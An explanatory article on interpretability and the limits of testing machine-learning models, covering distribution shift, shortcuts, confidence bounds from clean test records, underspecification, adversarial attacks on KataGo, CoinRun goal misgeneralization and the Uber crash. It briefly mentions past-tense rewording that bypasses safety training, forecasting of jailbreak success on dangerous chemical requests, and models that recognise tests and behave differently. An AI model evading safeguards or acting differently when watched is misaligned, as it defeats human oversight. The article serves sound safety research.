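# Why interpretability matters: failures outside tested cases and reliance on flawed training data

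## Two questions that a good test score leaves open

Interpretability is the study of how a machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs, in terms a person can check. People usually judge a model by how often it gives the right answer on a set of test examples, but this does not show why the answers are right. A hospital can have a program that reads X-rays very accurately while nobody, there or at the company that built it, knows what in the image the program responds to. For many purposes this does no harm. Where errors are serious, there are two worries. The model may fail badly on some input nobody tried, or its good score may depend on a flaw in the data.

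### What the test measures

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large neural network, such as those used for image recognition and chatbots, has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. In supervised learning, the standard method, developers collect a training set of examples that each pair an input with its right answer, such as a scan with a diagnosis. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model's answers are close to the recorded ones.

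Success on the training set proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise it. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exam papers and freezes when faced with a new question. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the model on those, which is called a held-out test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting the data this way as the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

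If the test holds M examples, and L measures how far the model's answer f(x) falls from the right answer y, then the test error is an average:

(1/M) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(y_M, f(x_M))]

Developers want to know a model's generalization error, which is its average error over an endless stream of fresh examples. This is slightly different from its test error, the average over the test set. According to *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the generalization error provided that the test items come from the distribution of interest. A distribution here means which inputs turn up, how often, and with what right answers.

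Developers often shuffle one collection of examples and split it in two, so the training and test examples come from the same source. Shuffling can't show whether that source resembles the clinic or the road where the model will work. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and testing and those it receives in use. *Generalization* states that once shift is possible, we can't conclude anything about performance without a further assumption about how the two distributions relate.

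The score is also an average, which makes it a poor measure of safety. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and uncertainty applies when they are unknown. Training a model to minimise its average error does not reduce this uncertainty. The usual error measure also doesn't account for harm. The squared difference between prediction and truth is the same number whether the prediction sets the compression of a video stream or informs a prison sentence. A model with an excellent average can still fail catastrophically, meaning that it makes an error so harmful that even a rare occurrence is unacceptable.

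### An input nobody tried, and a flaw nobody noticed

Can the model fail badly on inputs unlike those its developers tested? *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, mentions a face detector that worked well on all benchmarks but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the whole image. The training data contained no such pictures. Varshney explains that such gaps are dangerous because large parts of the space of possible inputs may hold no training examples, and there the model's answer depends entirely on the built-in tendencies of the training method.

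A good test score also leaves open whether the model succeeds by using a flaw in the data that its developers have not noticed. The same chapter describes a startup, which its writers knew at first hand, that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so using differences in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise or alcohol that were unrelated to the disease. If the company had held back a fifth of its samples as a test, those would also have come from sick older men and healthy students, so the score would have been excellent.

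More data of the same kind does not help here. Testing on another thousand patients and another thousand students would only have made the company more confident in a meaningless score, because the test data has the same flaw as the training data, and a model that relies on the flaw is marked correct. The face detector has a different problem, which is that its test leaves out close-ups. Adding them would lower the score, and this is easy to do, but somebody has to think of close-ups first.

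The two problems overlap. The startup's test included no healthy seventy-year-old men, and a classifier that went by age would fail on one. A rule that works only as long as a quirk of the data holds is called a shortcut, and shortcuts are one cause of failure on new inputs. The chapter gives the example of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. Developers added synthetic training images from a game engine, and the detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

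Still, either problem can occur without the other. A model can fail on a new input even when its training data contains no flaw for it to rely on, because the data didn't determine how it would behave on that input. A model that relies on a shortcut can keep giving right answers for years if the quirk behind the shortcut is also present in use. The shortcut may still be objectionable, as when a credit model predicts repayment well by using a proxy for race.

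General-purpose language models have both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice benchmarks, which inflates their scores, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every kind of failure. For instance, rewording a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to bypass safety training. The report also cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, even though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

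### What it means to interpret a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or present it in terms a human can understand. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as a field that studies how to understand the decisions of existing systems and how to design systems whose decisions are easy to understand.

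Rudner and Toner's example of an easy case is a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It multiplies each by one parameter and adds the results, so anyone who reads the parameters can see how much each year of age or schooling adds to the prediction. A deep neural network passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. Researchers can look up every parameter and know exactly what arithmetic the network performs, so Rudner and Toner point out that the common term "black box" is not quite right. But researchers can't readily link those numbers to concepts people care about, or explain why the network labeled a picture of a cat "dog".

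"Black box" can also describe, more exactly, the kind of access someone has to a model. Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the parameters, the activations, the gradients (which measure how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box method reads or changes the model's internal values. The held-out test is a black-box method. Other black-box methods can expose a flaw, for example by altering one feature of an input and checking whether the answer changes, but someone must first choose the feature. White-box methods might reveal that the model depends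 on a feature nobody thought to test.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a particular loan application, while a global one describes the patterns a model uses in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people who need to justify a decision want local explanations and people looking for bias want global ones. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the output, holds for that image only. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Sensible maps for a hundred test photographs are some evidence about how the model will treat an untested one, but they don't describe how it works in general.

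Researchers can either explain a finished model, which is called post-hoc interpretability, or build a readable one from the start, which is called intrinsic interpretability. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the second approach interpretability by design. Post-hoc methods have long been the default because they work on existing models and do not affect their accuracy. However, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), they rely on approximations of the model rather than its own computation, so their explanations can be wrong about the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this to training, which optimises a standard model only for prediction and does not tie the terms of a later explanation to whatever produces the output.

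Varshney concedes that a readable model may be somewhat less accurate on the ordinary test, but accepts the loss because people can then notice and remove quirks the model has picked up. Simple types of model are not always readable. Lipton observes that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

Even with a correct interpretation, people may need outside knowledge to recognise a fault. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) distinguishes finding the component or behaviour that matters from relating it to what people know about the subject. In the blood-test case, learning that the classifier depended on a hormone would have alarmed only someone who knew that the hormone varies with age.

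### Why accuracy was not enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim raise both worries in the opening paragraph of their paper. Developers might be unable to list all the tests that a semi-autonomous car needs for safe operation, or all the confounds (misleading associations in the data) that might make a credit-scoring system discriminate. In such cases, Doshi-Velez and Kim write, people fall back on interpretability, because if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound.

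They call the underlying condition incompleteness, meaning that part of the problem is missing from its formal statement. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about formally. For the car, nobody can list every scenario in which it may fail. For the lender, "fair" may be too abstract to encode, and there may be a bias that nobody considered beforehand. If designers leave a goal out of the formal statement, the system cannot be optimised for it and a test cannot measure it.

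Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation is unnecessary when a system's errors have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and used the system long enough to trust it, as with postal-code sorting. The second condition also covers aircraft collision avoidance, so high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, was more sceptical. He found that papers gave varied and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, and that many called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the reasons into trust, the search for causes, transfer to unfamiliar settings, useful information for human decision-makers, and fairness. He objected that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability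 serves no purpose.

Lipton argues that the demand for interpretability arises when performance on the test set doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model. The magazine version of his paper gives the example of a collection of pictures where nothing is orange except basketballs. A classifier trained on these pictures could end up labelling anything orange "basketball". It would score well on held-out images, where the same coincidence holds, but fail on a pumpkin. The accuracy figure doesn't reveal the flaw in the data or the failure on an untested input. Lipton also warns that a post-hoc explanation tuned to satisfy its audience can be plausible but misleading.

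In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluating a model should include finding out how it reaches its answers, because two models can behave identically while one computes the answer soundly and the other uses a brittle rule of thumb. For this, they argue, claims about a model's insides must meet the same standards as other scientific claims, and they tie each standard to a use. To repair a known fault, engineers need a claim that is falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. To expose faulty reasoning behind right answers, they need a claim that is reproducible and holds on inputs beyond those that suggested it. To foresee failures, they need a claim that is predictive.

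They work through an example from translation. The English phrase "the doctor" doesn't specify a gender, but Spanish requires one, so a model that writes *el doctor* has treated the doctor as a man. Suppose researchers find a neuron, a single entry in the activations, that causes the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it may respond to men, in which case the model is using the masculine form correctly. Every training example fits both explanations. Only inputs that break the link, such as a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a nurse, can distinguish them. Researchers therefore still need new test cases, but an interpretation helps them decide which ones to write.

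A flaw in the training data does not prove that the model is flawed, which takes separate evidence. Lee and colleagues cite the case of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task let models find the right answer from only one sentence of the pair, but later work found that models trained on full pairs did not necessarily use this shortcut.

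Lee and colleagues grade four common families of method against these standards, and none meets all three. Attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of its input, meet none. Concept bottleneck models, which route each prediction through concepts that experts have labelled, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list, fail on reproducibility. The grades are Lee and colleagues' judgement of published work and involved no new experiments, but some of that work is quite specific. In one case, researchers used text in chat format to link a feature to a chatbot's refusals, but the feature failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

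## How much a clean test record can prove

Suppose developers test a model on 3,000 inputs and it handles every one correctly. The model may never fail, or it may fail so rarely that none of the 3,000 inputs triggered a failure. Developers can use simple probability to estimate how high the failure rate could still be, as long as the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use.

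### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and if the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

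p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all n tests, the rule of three gives 3/n as the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate. At any higher failure rate, a run of n tests would come out clean less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For a program that a clinic runs a hundred times a day, that allows at most about one failure every ten days. For a service with 10 million uses a day, it allows up to 10,000 failures a day, though the real number may be zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the service's developers would need 30 million clean tests, equal to three days of its traffic.

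The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader notices every failure. If the 3,000 inputs are 100 questions reworded 30 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the bound would be closer to 3%.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers who certify safety-critical software faced this statistical problem decades ago. Rules for civil aircraft required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

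*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test life-critical real-time software. Software doesn't wear out, but its failures still occur at random because the inputs that trigger its existing faults arrive unpredictably. If each input causes a failure with probability p, and the program receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). If the requirement is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures, running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed that p stays constant and that the test reproduces real operating conditions, and both assumptions make the job easier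 than it would really be.

Littlewood and Strigini found no good way around the limits of testing. One idea is to fix each bug as it turns up, plot the improvement in reliability and extend the line. For one experimental program, the line reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years. They explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent errors show up early, leaving those that rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

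Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is likely to make others fail too.

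Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how confident an observer should be after watching a system run without failure for t hours. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so 1,000 clean hours justify only even odds on the next 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion clean hours, unless the observer had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

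In other kinds of engineering, test results often support conclusions about untested cases. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 20, so engineers can test a heavy load and draw conclusions about lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software normally lacks this continuity, and that its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but that confidence in the results then depends on whether the simulation and the automatic check of the answers can be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

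*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do it.

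A real fleet will have some deaths, and then the distances grow. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock give these distances for three kinds of event:

| What the driving has to establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
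| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet. The RAND report's figure of 400 years assumes only 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, but those cars would have to be on public roads long before anyone knew their death rate.

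The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is more than enough to measure how often common events happen. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) needed only about 50 million miles to find 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles, and even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that RAND gives as the minimum.

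### When use differs from testing

These figures all assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source. A model's overall failure rate is the sum, over all kinds of input, of how common each kind is multiplied by how often the model fails on it, so the rate can change when the mix of inputs does. Suppose one kind makes up 0.1% of the test source, and the model always fails on it and never on anything else. About one in twenty runs of 3,000 tests would contain no example of that kind, and the record would be clean. If that kind is 100 times more common in use, the model fails on 10% of inputs. At 10 million uses a day, the worst case rises from 10,000 failures to a million.

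In general, if no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3c/n. But developers rarely know c. They can compare the mix of languages or topics in the two sources, but they may not have thought to measure the difference that matters. If a kind of input occurs in use but never in the test source, no value of c is large enough, so there is no bound. The face detector whose test data contained no close-ups could have passed a million more tests from the same source and still failed on every close-up.

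Waymo's record shows why it matters where a test record comes from. Its safety page compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. In November 2026 it paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones. As Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, California regulators had called the cars an "imminent hazard". The cars can have a good average on city streets and still drive poorly past freeway roadworks, because that average includes no freeway roadworks.

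A change of source doesn't always cause failures. In a June 2026 update, Waymo wrote that its safety held up as it moved into new places, including Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. But the company had to drive in Atlanta to find this out, and that distance is still short for judging the worst crashes. Human drivers would average about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over those miles, so they would have none about 30% of the time.

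The mix of inputs to a language model can change quickly, because people find new uses for the model and some users look for inputs that make it fail, then repeat them. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even a test set copied from real use would then not prove how the model behaves outside the test.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three counts every passed test the same, although some passes are closer to failure than others. A chatbot that passes a test by refusing a dangerous request might refuse it every time or only 99 times in 100, because it picks its words partly at random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures that don't appear in a small test.

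For each test prompt they measure what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate how high this probability will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It has these steps:

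1. Turn each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test, and for each one note what share of the prompts score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line through those ten points: ln(share) = a × s + b. The slope a is negative, since fewer prompts reach the higher scores.
4. For a deployment of N prompts, set the share to 1/N and solve for the score, s = −(ln N + b)/a. Converting this back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst prompt.

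With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores run from roughly the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000. A line fitted to those scores extends the trend to the worst 1 in 100,000. There is some theoretical reason to expect a line, because the extreme end of a broad class of distributions approaches this shape.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The misses could be large, since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low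 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key ingredient, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Forecasting improves on counting passes because a developer can get a warning from a test in which nothing went wrong. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take the results as support for combining such forecasts with better ways of estimating probabilities too small to sample directly.

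The forecasts depend on two assumptions. Jones and colleagues draw test and deployment prompts from the same source, so the method doesn't account for differences between the two. They also assume the line stays straight beyond the last point. They checked this for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot answers billions of prompts a day. They expect the line to hold at that scale too, but no experiment has shown this.

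A line through the ten highest test scores could mispredict the rarest failures if they have a different cause from the more common ones. A model might give dangerous answers whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in 10 million. A test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss the phrase. The ten highest scores will then come from prompts that are risky for other reasons, so the line carries no information about the phrase. Butler and Finelli describe the same danger with voting programs. Two versions might fail together once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence could calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

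People can have good grounds for believing more than a test record shows. Another contributor to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread objects that RAND treated a car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it, when nobody would build one without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The contributor would instead ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can make up for a short test, but insist that those beliefs need a scientific foundation. A clean record by itself bounds only the average failure rate on inputs from the same source as the tests. To claim more, developers need other knowledge of the model, such as whether anything in it would make it treat a rare or unfamiliar input differently from the ones they tried.

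## How models fail on inputs nobody tested

Training corrects a model's answers only on the training examples. Many parameter settings give the same answers on those examples but different answers elsewhere, and training returns only one of them. Underspecification means that many different models fit the training data and pass the held-out test equally well.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates underspecification with a standard epidemic model. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can therefore be used to estimate β − 1/D, but not β or D separately.

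Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day. The model fits the early data equally well with a transmission rate of β = 0.15 a day and an infectious period of D = 20 days, or with β = 1.1 and D = 1. But its equations put the peak at 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and 0.4% in the second. More case counts from the same early weeks would not show which is right. Telling them apart would require data from patients on how long they stay infectious.

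Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so the data leave even more undecided.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this ambiguity in neural networks by training the same network several times on the same data. In most experiments they changed only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the parameters' starting values. They checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then gave them stress tests designed to depart from the training data.

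| Task | Models | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Naming objects, with a larger network trained on more images (BiT) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
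| Scoring how similar two sentences are (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with job statistics: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of gender associations with job statistics: 0.26 to 0.51 |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied between random seeds more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. A larger network was more accurate throughout, but its accuracy still depended on the seed.

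D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested BERT, an early language model, for stereotypes. For example, a model might rate "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They measured how closely such preferences followed the real share of women in each job. Models trained from some random seeds followed the statistics closely and others much less so, but both groups did about equally well at the task itself.

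The medical results matter more for safety. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease scored similarly on the held-out test, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the true rates of disease) on the familiar cameras, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that variation.

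Another 15 models predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell by different amounts. In two models that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed involved different patients or times. A hospital choosing between these two models by their held-out scores could not have known which patients its choice would affect.

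If the data had forced a bad rule on the network, every seed should have produced the same defect. This distinguishes underspecification from cases where a shortcut scores better than the right rule. Underspecified training could also have produced a better model with the same score. In a preliminary experiment, a kidney model trained without any record of the time did just as well on the held-out test.

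People therefore cannot use held-out scores to choose between such models. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences with stress tests, and each test required somebody to suspect beforehand that cameras, clocks or stereotypes might matter. Their results don't show whether people could choose by looking inside the models.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without finding the weakness that Wang, Gleave and colleagues described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network for its reply to any position, but could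 not read its parameters.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary then lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained against the repaired program, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

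The adversary loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

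In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its practice games to begin from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. First, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. Second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a different design called a vision transformer.

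The table gives the win rates of adversaries that capture rings. "Search" is roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more search makes it play better.

| Program under attack | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, with no training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, with some training on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
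| KataGo in December 2023, with more | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A Go program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Still, none of the defended programs was safe, and the December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to rings. An adversary could get it to give away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games that way when the program searched 512 positions.

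The cause remains uncertain. KataGo's developer had suspected that a convolutional network judges the safety of a group of stones by a local method that breaks down on large groups. The result with the vision transformer counts against this, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper vision transformer would avoid the problem. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore strategies like this one.

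Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar, but at layer 26 a few channels, or groups of activations, differed strongly. Training on rings changed those channels. This is good evidence that the weakness shows up in the network's activations, but the researchers already knew about rings when they chose the two positions. To find the weakness beforehand, someone would have had to work out how KataGo judges whether a group is safe and notice that the method fails on a ring.

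### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal misgeneralization* means a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Software can generate endless levels, so researchers used the game to measure how well a trained player, called an agent, handles levels it has never seen.

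In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that earned a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

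Success rates alone can hide an agent's failure to learn the intended goal. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time. But a baseline agent collected it 55.50% of the time, because the coin is often in the path of a character running right. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and after passing it, the agent continued to the right.

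In training, "run right", "get the coin" and "go to the tall wall at the end" all earned the same reward. Running right appears to be easier to learn than getting the coin, and further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured it over going to the wall as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The hundred thousand training levels varied widely in their obstacles, but the three rules earned the same reward in all of them.

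When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But the amount of variation needed is hard to predict. In a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

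Inspection might have revealed the wrong goal before anyone moved the coin, because a method that measured how much the coin affected the agent's moves should have found a weak effect. But Langosco and colleagues report that the actor, which chose the agent's moves, and the critic, which estimated future reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic could therefore have predicted the agent's moves wrongly.

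### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records a dry road with working street lights, so the conditions were not extreme.

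Connecticut Public (2018) quotes the board's preliminary finding that the self-driving system was "operating normally at the time of the crash", with no faults or diagnostic messages. The software's design did not allow for the situation, however. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict that she would cross, because she was not in a crosswalk. It also kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

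The software was only part of the cause. The car had a human operator to take over if something went wrong, and she told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's interface. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that video from inside the car showed her looking for long periods towards where she had put her phone.

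This is the weakest of the four cases for interpretability. The system's design didn't allow for people crossing elsewhere. Engineers could have found this gap by reading the design and asking what the car would do about such a person, and then staged the situation on a test track. Knowing more about the car's neural networks might have explained the changing labels, but nobody needed that knowledge to discover the missing case.

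### An exercise that reached the real internet

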